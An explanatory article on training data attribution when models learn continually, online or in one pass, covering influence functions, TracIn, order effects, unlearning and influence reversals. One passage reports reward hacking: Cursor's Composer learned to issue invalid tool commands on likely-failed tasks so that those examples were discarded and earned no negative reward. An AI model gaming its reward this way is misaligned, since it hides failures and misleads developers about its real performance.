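# Data attribution under continual and online learning

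## What does it mean to attribute a model's behaviour to training examples?

Training data attribution means estimating how a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. Developers use it to debug models and to decide which data to keep, and some researchers want to use it to credit or pay the people who own the data. Its standard methods come from statistics and suit a simple situation in which somebody collects a dataset, fits a model to it until the fit stops improving, and then wants to know which data points mattered.

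Developers now train many models on one dataset after another, or on an endless stream of data, and a large language model may see most of its examples only once. Sometimes the new data are people's reactions to the model itself. An early example may have a lasting effect on the model or almost none, and an attribution method designed for repeated training on one fixed dataset can misjudge that effect.

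### Training by gradient steps

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. The loss measures how badly the network does on an example: for a language model, the loss on a sentence is high when the model gave the words of that sentence a low probability. Training lowers the loss by small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss on each one, a vector that gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. It then moves all the weights a little way downhill:

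$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L(z_{ki},\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the weights at step $k$, $z_{k1},\dots,z_{kB}$ for the $B$ examples in the batch, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta_k$ for the learning rate.

A training example affects the model only through the gradients it contributes at the steps where it appears. Each contribution changes the weights slightly, and training adds a great many other changes to the same weights. The final weights contain no record of which example produced which change.

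### The leave-one-out effect

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and the user wonders which of the documents in its training data are responsible. The leave-one-out effect gives this question a definite meaning. Take one document out of the training data, train the model again from the start, and see how much the model's behaviour changes. Write $D$ for the dataset, $z$ for the document, $\theta^*(D)$ for the weights that training on $D$ produces, and $f(q,\theta)$ for whatever one measures on the query $q$ (here, the loss on the sentence about Warsaw). Then

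$$\mathrm{LOO}(z,q) = f\big(q,\theta^*(D\setminus\{z\})\big) - f\big(q,\theta^*(D)\big)$$

A positive value means that the loss is higher without the document, so the document helped.

The leave-one-out definition is simple, but it has two problems. The first is that removing one example may have no effect when many others contain the same information. If thousands of pages name Warsaw as Poland's capital, removing any one of them will probably change nothing, although together they are the reason for the model's answer. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) raised this objection about copies and near copies. The second problem is that two training runs on identical data usually end with different weights because of chance. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that the leave-one-out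 effect is highly sensitive to this randomness. One remedy is to average over it, as *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does by defining the target of attribution as the model's expected behaviour over random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the batches.

Another remedy is to remove more than one example. Sindlinger and colleagues filter out of a training corpus all the sentences with a given property, such as a fact or a grammatical construction. They train one model with those sentences and another without them, to check that the model learned the property from those sentences. But even removing one example at a time requires a new training run for every example, which is infeasible for a large language model.

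### The influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Statisticians had used the technique for decades when Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to deep learning. They started from a softer version of the question. Instead of deleting an example outright, let its share in the training loss vary slightly, and work out how the best-fitting weights move in response. Calculus gives the rate of that movement. Following it in a straight line to the point where the example's share reaches zero gives an estimate for removal. With $N$ training examples,

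$$\mathrm{LOO}(z,q) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta f(q,\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left, starting with the training gradient, $\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$, which describes the example's remaining pull on the trained weights. At the minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. If one example is removed, the weights shift until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. An example that the model already fits perfectly has a gradient near zero, so the formula gives it almost no influence, while an outlier with a high loss can have a large influence.

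The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, converts the pull into a change in the weights. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, here averaged over the training data, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction of weight space. Koh and Liang describe the inverse as capturing the "resistance" of the other training points. The weights barely shift in directions where the loss curves steeply, because even a small move would greatly increase the loss on the other examples, but the same pull moves them far in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

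The remaining quantity is the query gradient, $\nabla_\theta f(q,\theta^*)$, which measures how strongly the behaviour responds to a change in the weights. A change at right angles to this gradient leaves the model's answer about Warsaw the same.

In a toy case, the model is a single number, and the loss on an example is half the squared distance between the two. The best-fitting number is then the average of the data. Suppose ten examples have an average of 5 and one of them is 14. Removing the 14 lowers the average to 4, a true change of −1. The gradient at that example is 5 − 14 = −9 and the Hessian is 1, so the approximate formula gives a change of −9/10, or −0.9, which is a relative error of 10 per cent. With a thousand examples, the relative error would be 0.1 per cent.

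Every quantity in the formula is computed from the finished model. If the loss has a single minimum, the data alone determine where it lies, so the path training took to reach it doesn't matter. Anyone with the final weights and the training data can therefore compute the score without a record of the training run. (Unrolling methods do need that record, because they differentiate through the sequence of training steps.) But the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, so practical versions approximate it, for instance by factorising it layer by layer.

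Koh and Liang tested the estimate on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has the bowl shape that the derivation requires. They took the 500 training images of handwritten digits with the largest predicted influence on a misclassified test image, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. Results for language models are more mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three versions of the method on small models, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or construction under study. A high score therefore does not prove that the text states the fact, though the ranking may still be correct, since a sentence can affect what a model says about Warsaw without naming Poland's capital.

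Garima and colleagues introduced TracIn, which does not use the Hessian. It uses several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. At each checkpoint, it takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient and multiplies it by the learning rate. It then adds up the results across checkpoints. TracIn uses this product because a small gradient step on the training example lowers the loss on the query by roughly that amount.

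### Four assumptions

The influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect only if four conditions hold: the order of the examples does not matter, training has converged, the model was trained on one fixed dataset, and the model does not affect the contents of that dataset.

Order does not matter in the toy case, because an average is the same in any order. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition, which is that the loss must be strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and training must run until it reaches that point. Neural networks do not have such a loss, and the same example can have a different effect early in training than late. The checkpoint version of TracIn also ignores order. Garima and colleagues counted this as an improvement, since another run would visit the data in a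 different order. Their argument is reasonable if the data come in random order, but much weaker if the order itself helped shape the model.

The derivation assumes convergence because it compares two minima, one with the example and one without. If training stopped while the weights were still changing, the shift in the minimum differs from the shift in where training would have stopped. Away from a true minimum, the Hessian can also have zero curvature in some directions, so that it has no inverse, or negative curvature, so that its inverse has the wrong sign in those directions. Standard repairs make the matrix usable again, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite work showing that the repaired formula estimates something other than the leave-one-out effect. Garima and colleagues thought that modern networks rarely, if ever, reach even moderately precise convergence. TracIn does not depend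 on convergence, but it divides the fall in the query's loss over one training run among the examples, which is a different quantity from the effect of leaving an example out.

The third condition is easy to overlook because the Hessian and the balance of pulls are both averages over "the dataset", which assumes it is clear which dataset is meant. Bae and colleagues describe a model that trains on one dataset and then on another. One could score an example from the first dataset by pooling the two and applying the formula to the pool, but that treats the final weights as optimal on both. They may well not be, since training on new data can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities or knowledge.

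Leave-one-out retraining removes an example and trains again with everything else unchanged, which makes sense only if everything else would have been the same without that example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) points out that influence functions, TracIn and related methods share this premise, since they assume that perturbing a training point leaves the later training data unchanged. When a model's actions determine what data it gets next, an example also affects the final weights by changing what data the model later collects.

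### Training regimes that break them

Continual learning means training one model on a succession of tasks or datasets without starting again. It breaks the assumption of a single fixed dataset, and usually the assumption of convergence too, since the final weights fit the latest task and may no longer fit the earlier ones as well. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies a typical case, using data from the engineering company Bosch to predict when machines will need maintenance across 25 product configurations that entered production over five years. The machines generate too much sensor data for the company to keep all of it and retrain repeatedly, but the older configurations are still running and need good predictions. If the company could retrain from scratch on its whole archive, each model would have one identifiable dataset behind it.

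Online learning means updating a model as each new example or batch arrives, so there is never a fixed dataset. The model also can't be assumed to have converged, because it typically takes only a step or so on each arrival. If new examples are reactions to the model's earlier behaviour, the data also depend on the model.

In single-pass training, the model uses each example once. Wang and colleagues note that this is common for large language models because their datasets are so large. Even if the dataset is fixed and does not depend on the model, training does not converge, so the order of the examples matters. This is because training never returns to earlier examples to balance their competing effects on the model.

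A non-stationary stream is a sequence of training data whose distribution changes over time. Bosch's sensor readings are an example, because new products keep changing what normal operation looks like. Pooling the stream into one dataset produces a mixture that may not match the data the model was trained on at any one time, and weights that suit the most recent data need not minimise the loss on the pool. The assumption of one fixed dataset therefore fails. Order also matters, because training on the same data in reverse would leave the model fitted to the oldest products. If the model itself changes the distribution, the assumption that the data do not depend on the model fails too.

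These regimes can overlap. For example, a language model trained once on its main corpus and then through several rounds of specialised training combines single-pass training with continual learning.

### Deployed models that keep learning

Most chatbots do not learn while in use. Developers adjust the weights in large chunks before release, and telling a model during a chat that it did well does not change them, according to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) expect that language models will instead keep receiving updates throughout their lifetime.

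*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes Tab, a model in the AI code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains Tab by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they earn a high reward and less likely when they earn a low one. In the post's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0, so the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if the user's chance of accepting it is above 25%. Rolling out a new checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

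*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company was doing something similar with Composer, its larger coding model, and could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Both posts are the company's own account, but they describe the mechanism in enough detail to show why attribution is difficult. The training method works best on data from the current version of the model, so each version generates the data for the next. If one batch of user reactions had been missing on Monday morning, the Monday afternoon model would have made different suggestions, and users would have reacted to those instead.

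Composer also developed a behaviour that one would like to trace to particular training examples. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid tool command. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because that way it never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures. Identifying which interactions started the habit is much harder, because all four assumptions fail at once.

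### What counts as a belief

Attribution needs a measurable behaviour, and for factual claims the most useful one is often belief. A model's belief in a claim $c$ is the probability it gives the claim over its denial, where this is stable across rephrasings:

$$b(c) = \frac{P(c)}{P(c)+P(\neg c)}$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" over its negation, and about the same to "Poland's capital is Warsaw" over its negation. The model then has a belief in this sense. If the probability were only 0.4 for the second wording, the model would have learned a phrase but not a belief. The definition concerns only probabilities, not whether the model understands the claim.

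Sindlinger and colleagues use a related test that compares a claim with rival answers instead of with its denial, though they do not call the result a belief. Their benchmark contains 7,731 relations between two entities, each phrased in three ways, and the model has to rank the right answer above all the other candidates, about 32 on average. Small models do badly. The original GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, gets 7.1% right in its small version and 10.1% in its medium one, so a researcher who wants to trace beliefs in models of that size first has to check that the models have any.

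The definition fits the influence function well because the formula is linear in the query gradient. The logarithm of $P(c)/P(\neg c)$ is the loss on the denial minus the loss on the claim, so an example's influence on it is the difference between its influences on the two sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues rank training examples by a difference of this kind. Subtracting cancels much of what the two sentences share, such as the words "capital" and "Poland", and leaves the part of the score that relates to which one the model favours.

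## Why does the order of training examples change their influence?

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway to the target of one example. The model trains once on each of two examples, one with target 1 and one with target 0. If the target-1 example comes first, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5 and then down to 0.25. If it comes last, the weight stays at 0 for one step and then moves to 0.5. Without the target-1 example, the weight would end at 0. So that example adds 0.25 to the final weight if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes last.

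These are ordinary gradient steps, with half the squared distance to the target as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5. The order matters because each step moves the weights, and the next gradient depends on where they are. Write $\theta_{ab}$ for the weights after a step on example $a$ and then a step on example $b$, and $g$ and $H$ for the gradient and Hessian of each example's loss at the starting weights. For a small learning rate $\eta$,

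$$\theta_{ab}-\theta_{ba}\approx \eta^2\,(H_b\,g_a-H_a\,g_b)$$

In the worked case, the target-1 example has a gradient of −1, the target-0 example has a gradient of 0, and both Hessians are 1. The formula gives 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25, which is exactly the gap between ending at 0.25 and ending at 0.5. In real networks $\eta^2$ is tiny, so swapping two neighbouring examples makes almost no difference. Swapping two whole datasets can make a much larger difference, because moving a thousand steps on one past a thousand steps on the other takes a million such swaps.

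### What the influence function misses

An influence function uses only the final weights, so it gives duplicates of an example the same score wherever in training they occurred, as Wang and colleagues point out. Suppose the training stream has the targets 1, 0, 1, and the weight goes to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625. The weight would have ended at 0.5 without the early copy of the target-1 example and at 0.25 without the late copy, so the copies contributed 0.125 and 0.375 respectively. The influence function predicts that removing either copy changes the weight by −0.125. This happens to be right for the early copy but is only a third of the true change for the late one.

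The formula can also be wrong about which of two runs an example influenced more. In the original two-example case, it predicts that removing the target-1 example causes a change of −0.375 when that example came first and −0.25 when it came last. The true changes are −0.25 and −0.5. The formula gives the example too much influence in the first case because the later step moved the weight away from the example's target, which made its gradient larger.

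Wang and colleagues found the same problem in a small network trained for three passes over images of handwritten digits. They removed an image either from the last pass alone or from all three, and retrained. The influence function gave the same score in both settings, and its scores correlated only very weakly with the measured effects.

### Removing one occurrence from one run

To account for the order of training examples, an influence estimate needs a target that depends on that order. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) proposed one for models trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes gradient steps on random batches. It compares the actual run with a hypothetical one that starts from the same initial weights and goes through the same sequence of batches, but with one example missing. The difference between the two runs' weights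 is called the SGD-influence. It is defined at every step, whether or not the model has reached a minimum, which is useful because developers often stop training early on purpose.

Hara and colleagues removed every use of the example. Wang and colleagues narrowed the definition to one occurrence, meaning one use of the example at one training step, and named the result the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. Let $z$ occur at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps. The altered run has the same weights up to that step, and then

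$$\theta'_{s+1}=\theta_s-\frac{\eta_s}{B}\sum_{z_{si}\neq z}\nabla_\theta L(z_{si},\theta_s),\qquad \theta'_{k+1}=\theta'_k-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L(z_{ki},\theta'_k)\ \text{ for } k>s$$

The effect on a query $q$ is the loss without the occurrence minus the loss with it:

$$\mathrm{TSLOO}_s(z,q)=L(q,\theta'_T)-L(q,\theta_T)$$

A positive value means that the occurrence helped, as with the leave-one-out effect defined earlier. (Wang and colleagues give their ordinary leave-one-out effect the opposite sign, so comparing the two quantities in their paper requires flipping one of them.) The later batches contain the same examples in both runs, but their gradients differ because the weights differ. An exact calculation requires rerunning training from step $s$. It is possible to estimate the value without a rerun by using a product of step Jacobians, the matrices that carry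 a small change in the weights through each later update.

In single-pass training, removing an occurrence of an example is the same as removing the example. When an example recurs, the effects of removing each occurrence separately may not add up to the effect of removing them all. In the stream 1, 0, 1, removing only the first 1 changes the final weight by −0.125, and removing only the last changes it by −0.375, a total of −0.5. Removing both leaves the weight at 0, a change of −0.625. The difference arises because the last copy moves the weight further when the first is absent, which makes up for part of the missing copy's effect.

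### A particular run or a typical one

The trajectory-specific effect concerns a run that has already happened, so it is the right target for somebody who has found a bad habit in a deployed model and wants to know which data caused it. The average over random runs, which Bae and colleagues took as their target, suits somebody deciding whether to filter a dataset before the next training run, since that run may use another order and other initial weights. In the two-example case with a random order, the target-1 example adds 0.375 on average, which differs from what it adds in either order.

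Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, state the difference as a split of the prediction error. Let $f$ be the behaviour of a model after random training on some altered dataset, and $\hat f$ a prediction made from the dataset alone. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

A better attribution method can reduce the first term on the right to zero. The other term is the variation between runs on identical data, which no choice of $\hat f$ affects. With the two examples above, the best prediction of the final weight is 0.375, and it is off by 0.125 every time. Ilyas and Engstrom remove this variation by fixing the initial weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that only which examples are included can change the outcome. They call this single-model attribution.

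They also note that predicting single runs is harder than predicting the average effect. With perfect predictions for single runs, one could average over many seeds (settings of the random choices) to get the average effect. But one can't tell from an average of 0.375 that the example adds 0.25 in one order and 0.5 in the other. This argument doesn't account for computation, though. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that, for a single query, their method takes three to five times as much computation as training, and an average would require that for every seed.

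In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset. They ask how the whole distribution of some behaviour, not just its average, changes when examples are missing. One can measure this change as a shift in the mean, a change in variance, or a distance between the two distributions. Suppose the two examples had targets 1 and −1. The final weight would be −0.25 or 0.25 depending on the order, with an average of 0. If both examples were removed, it would stay at 0. Removing the pair doesn't change the average, but it eliminates the variation between runs, which matters to a developer who wants retraining to give consistent results.

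Mlodozeniec and colleagues object to fixing the seed on practical grounds. If the batch size is constant, deleting one example moves every later example up a place, so the later batches still change and training may end in a different region of weight space. The trajectory-specific definition avoids this by leaving a gap in the batch. The altered run is therefore slightly artificial, which is a drawback when predicting what retraining would do but matters much less when working out what an occurrence of an example did in the original run.

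They also proved a result that partly justifies the influence function. Suppose training draws random batches from one fixed dataset, the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, and the weights settle into a local minimum. Then, under some further technical conditions, the estimate from unrolling (differentiating through the recorded training steps) converges to the influence function plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. The loss doesn't have to be convex. So in long training on randomly ordered data, the order mostly stops mattering, although the flat component can still depend on the path that training took. The result doesn't support using the influence function for training on a sequence of different datasets, because the batches are then not drawn at random from one fixed dataset.

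Averaging over random orders does not suit such a sequence either. For Bosch's data, random orders would include histories in which the newest machines came first, so it makes more sense to average over the initial weights and keep the sequence fixed.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) show in *MathaMAGICal* how far apart the two targets can be. They trained small language models on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, and scored blocks of 512 tokens by how much each one affected the loss on a kind of arithmetic problem absent from the training data. To check the scores, they removed random subsets of blocks, retrained from the same checkpoint, and computed the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual results. In four windows of 100 steps each, the median linear datamodeling score was at least 0.86. But the correlations between rankings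 of the same blocks across different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers were between −0.01 and 0.09.

An influence ranking can be almost exactly right about one run and worthless for the next, but patterns by type of data did carry over. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share of both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks. When the researchers deleted all the worked examples over eight passes, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of random data. For planning future training, it is probably better to attribute influence to types of data than to individual documents. However, most of the windows used only one seed.

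### Two datasets in two orders

The order of whole datasets matters in practice for machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, called the forget set. The usual ideal is retrain equivalence, where the model makes the same predictions as one trained from scratch on the remaining data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that a common kind of unlearning cannot achieve this for every training history.

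Their proof uses linear regression in two stages. Each stage fits one dataset, with inputs $X$ and targets $y$, and pays a penalty for moving away from the weights of the previous stage:

$$\|X\theta-y\|^2+\mu\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

This is ridge regression, except that the penalty pulls towards the old weights instead of towards zero. With one weight, one example (whose input is 1) and $\mu=1$, the solution lies halfway between the old weight and the target, so the worked case above is the smallest version of this model. In general, write $R_A=(X_A^\top X_A+\mu_A I)^{-1}$, and $R_B$ likewise. Starting from zero, training on dataset A and then B gives $\theta_{AB}$, and the reverse order gives $\theta_{BA}$:

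$$\theta_{AB}=R_BX_B^\top y_B+\mu_BR_B\,R_AX_A^\top y_A$$

$$\theta_{BA}=R_AX_A^\top y_A+\mu_AR_A\,R_BX_B^\top y_B$$

Dataset A contributes $R_AX_A^\top y_A$ when it comes last. When dataset B follows it, that contribution has an extra factor $\mu_BR_B$, which shrinks it in the directions that B's inputs occupy and leaves it unchanged in all others. B's contribution shrinks in the same way when A comes last. The two orders give the same result only if the datasets share no directions or the targets cancel exactly. Yu and colleagues show that each of these has probability zero for data drawn from continuous distributions.

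Now let both models unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent, which takes steps that raise the loss on that set. Let $X_U$ be the inputs of the forget set, $k$ its size and $\eta$ the step size. The targets cancel when one subtracts one model's update from the other's, and the gap between the models after $t$ steps is

$$\Delta_t=\Big(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U\Big)^{t}\,(\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA})$$

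Each step multiplies the gap between the two models by a number greater than 1 in every direction that the forget set occupies, so the gap grows exponentially in those directions. The models' predictions on test data also move apart exponentially. Once the models are far apart, they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

In the worked case, suppose we want to unlearn the target-1 example, and each ascent step increases the weight's distance from 1 by 10%. Retraining without the example would give a weight of 0. The model that saw this example first starts at 0.25 and reaches 0 after about three steps. The model that saw it last starts at 0.5 and needs about seven. Seven steps would take the first model past 0 to −0.46. Because the right number of steps depends on the training order, someone who doesn't know the order can't tell when to stop.

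The exponential growth comes from gradient ascent, not from the order itself. Ascent would amplify any difference between two models in those directions, including one due to random seeds, and the order matters because it guarantees such a difference. Practitioners stop after a small number of steps because long gradient ascent ruins a model whatever its history, so it was unclear whether the effect would appear soon enough to matter.

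Yu and colleagues tested this on five language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each base model on four datasets in sequence: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school maths problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three always kept the same relative order, while the refusals came first, second, third or last. Retraining without the refusals would therefore use the same sequence in all four cases. They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent and two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO. All three methods use gradients from the refusals only.

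On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the change in accuracy after unlearning differed by over 20 percentage points between orders for the larger models. With gradient ascent, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose by 5.9 points when the refusals had come first and fell by 22.5 points when they had come third. The table gives some of the forget scores, which measure how far the average log probability of refusal phrases fell.

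| Model and unlearning method | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, gradient ascent | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B, gradient ascent | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Qwen 14B, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SimNPO | 0.74 | 3.56 | 2.94 | 1.89 |
| Qwen 14B, SimNPO | 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.97 | 0.99 |

Unlearning was usually slowest when the refusals came last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. The negative score means that refusals became more likely after an attempt to unlearn them. Yu and colleagues mention one exception to the recency effect, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with SimNPO, but in their results the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with SimNPO also forgot more when the refusals came last than when they came first or second. The effect therefore held in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and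 method.

One likely reason is that a model fits its most recent data best, so the gradients on those data are small and gradient ascent starts slowly. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues found pairs among the Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that gave nearly identical predictions on both the refusals and the retained data before unlearning, but still diverged.

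In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues tested how training order affects what kind of forgetting takes place. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a refusal and two wordings of a harmful answer to each of 40 unsafe prompts, in all six possible orders, and then made it unlearn one of the wordings. In four orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, where the model had learned the target wording first, the alternative wording also became less likely.

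Because of training costs, the researchers repeated the runs with several seeds on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but not on the larger models. The Qwen results for different orders were distinct in the first few steps, but the uncertainty grew as unlearning went on. The researchers also did not measure how far each unlearned model was from a retrained one. They showed that the models diverge from each other, which is enough to show that the same procedure can't bring all of them to the same target.

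The theorem applies to methods that use only gradients on the forget set and ignore the training history. Yu and colleagues explicitly leave open what is possible for methods that also use the retained data, that prepare for unlearning during training, or that offer formal guarantees under stronger assumptions about access. The theorem also doesn't cover the influence function, because the Hessian in the influence function is an average over all the training data. But it does apply to a developer who has only a finished model and a list of documents to remove.

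### When the same data help and then harm

Order can change the sign of an example's influence as well as its size. In the single-weight example, suppose the query's target is 0.6. If the weight is at 0, a step on the target-1 example moves it to 0.5, much closer to the query's target. If the weight is already at 0.6, the same step moves it to 0.8 and makes the prediction worse.

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a richer case, where the reversal follows from what the model is learning at the time. They trained a two-layer linear network to list the features of various objects. Such a network learns the broadest distinctions first: animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example improved its predictions about the sparrow, since both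 are animals. Later, while it was learning to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made those predictions worse.

They checked this by retraining without the dog and comparing the losses throughout training, and the pattern matched their estimates. They also removed examples for only short periods. The damage was greatest when they removed an example during the period in which they had estimated its influence to be highest.

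Their estimates came from a version of the influence function that does not need a minimum. It considers many sets of weights near a checkpoint and asks whether those with a lower loss on one example also tend to have a lower loss on the other. In other words, it uses the covariance of the two losses. Suppose the model is passing from one stage to another, with a share $\pi$ of the probability on weights typical of the old stage. Then the covariance splits into two parts:

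$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=\overline{\mathrm{Cov}}_{\text{within}}+\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_i^{\text{old}}-\mu_i^{\text{new}})(\mu_j^{\text{old}}-\mu_j^{\text{new}})$$

Here $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the losses on the two examples, $\mu$ is the average loss on an example within a stage, and the barred term is the average covariance within the stages. The remaining term is largest in magnitude halfway through the transition. It is positive if the new stage lowers both losses, which makes each example appear to help the other, and negative if one loss falls and the other rises. An example's influence can therefore peak or change sign at a transition.

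The same researchers looked for such reversals in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Very early in training, training on opening delimiters such as left brackets helped the models predict closing ones, and vice versa. This relationship quickly reversed as the models learned to tell the two apart. This evidence is weaker than that from the small network because it consists of estimates averaged over classes of tokens, which the researchers did not confirm by retraining. The theory also describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Lee, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that its link to ordinary gradient training is still missing. They also ran one intervention on a small language model, giving extra weight to text with repeated patterns. This sped up the formation of the mechanism that continues such patterns, and the effect was much larger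 when they added the weight as the mechanism began to form than when they added it earlier.

Methods that add up an example's influence over the whole of training, as TracIn does, can hide reversals. If an example helped early and harmed late by the same amount, its total is zero, as it would be for an example that had no effect. Lee, Smith and colleagues accept that the total may be a fair estimate of the cumulative effect. But a developer deciding when to show the model that example, or whether to show it again, would need to know its early and late influence separately.

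## How do later updates shrink, keep or amplify an early example's influence?

Removing one occurrence of an example slightly changes the weights at one step, and later updates may shrink, keep or amplify that difference. In the single-weight example, the difference halves at every step. A large network's weights can differ in many directions, and the same later updates may erase a difference in one direction and amplify a difference in another.

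### The first-order formula

Suppose $z$ occurs at step $s$, and write $\delta_k=\theta'_k-\theta_k$ for the gap between the run without that occurrence and the actual run. The gap opens when the altered run skips one gradient:

$$\delta_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_s)$$

From then on, both runs use the same batches. Subtracting one run's update from the other's gives

$$\delta_{k+1}=\delta_k-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[\nabla_\theta L(z_{ki},\theta'_k)-\nabla_\theta L(z_{ki},\theta_k)\big]$$

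If the gap is small, the difference between the two gradients is roughly the Hessian times the gap. With $H_k$ for the average Hessian of the batch at step $k$, this becomes

$$\delta_{k+1}\approx(I-\eta_kH_k)\,\delta_k$$

The matrix $I-\eta_kH_k$ is the step Jacobian. Multiplying by one such matrix for every later step gives the gap at the end of training, and its dot product with the query gradient gives the estimated effect:

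$$\mathrm{TSLOO}_s(z,q)\approx\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_s)$$

Wang and colleagues trace the use of this formula in data attribution to Hara and colleagues. The formula uses the example's gradient at the weights the model had when it trained on the example, whereas the influence function uses the gradient at the final weights.

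In the worked case where the target-1 example comes first, skipping it changes the weight by −0.5. The later step multiplies this change by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which gives −0.25, the true change in the final weight. The calculation is exact because the loss is quadratic, so its Hessian is constant.

### Steep and flat directions

Suppose the learning rate $\eta$ and the Hessian stay the same for 200 later steps, and the gap lies along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue $\lambda$, which is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Each step then multiplies the gap by $1-\eta\lambda$.

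| $\eta\lambda$ | Factor per step | Fraction left after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.000035 |
| 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 0.90 |
| −0.01 | 1.01 | 7.3 |

Almost none of the early example's influence survives in the steep direction, while 90% survives in the nearly flat one. Where the curvature is negative, the two runs move further apart, so the influence grows. Bae and colleagues approximate the fraction that survives $K$ steps in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ as $e^{-\eta K\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the average learning rate. Ten times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate therefore erase about as much.

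The curvature in this formula comes from the later batches, since each $H_k$ is averaged over the examples at step $k$. A direction is steep if moving the weights along it sharply changes the loss on those examples. Suppose an early document changed how a model completes sentences about Warsaw. If later batches contain many such sentences, they pull both runs towards the same completions and the document's effect fades. If later batches don't cover Warsaw, and it shares few weights with the subjects they do cover, the effect stays.

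*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) computes the matrix that describes how a small change in a network's initial weights alters its final ones. The network had 4,810 weights, few enough to differentiate through the whole training run, and trained for 25 passes on images of handwritten digits. The matrix's singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks a change in each of 4,810 perpendicular directions. About 3,000 of these values were extremely close to 1, so training preserved changes in those directions almost perfectly. It amplified changes in about 500 directions and partly cancelled them in about 750.

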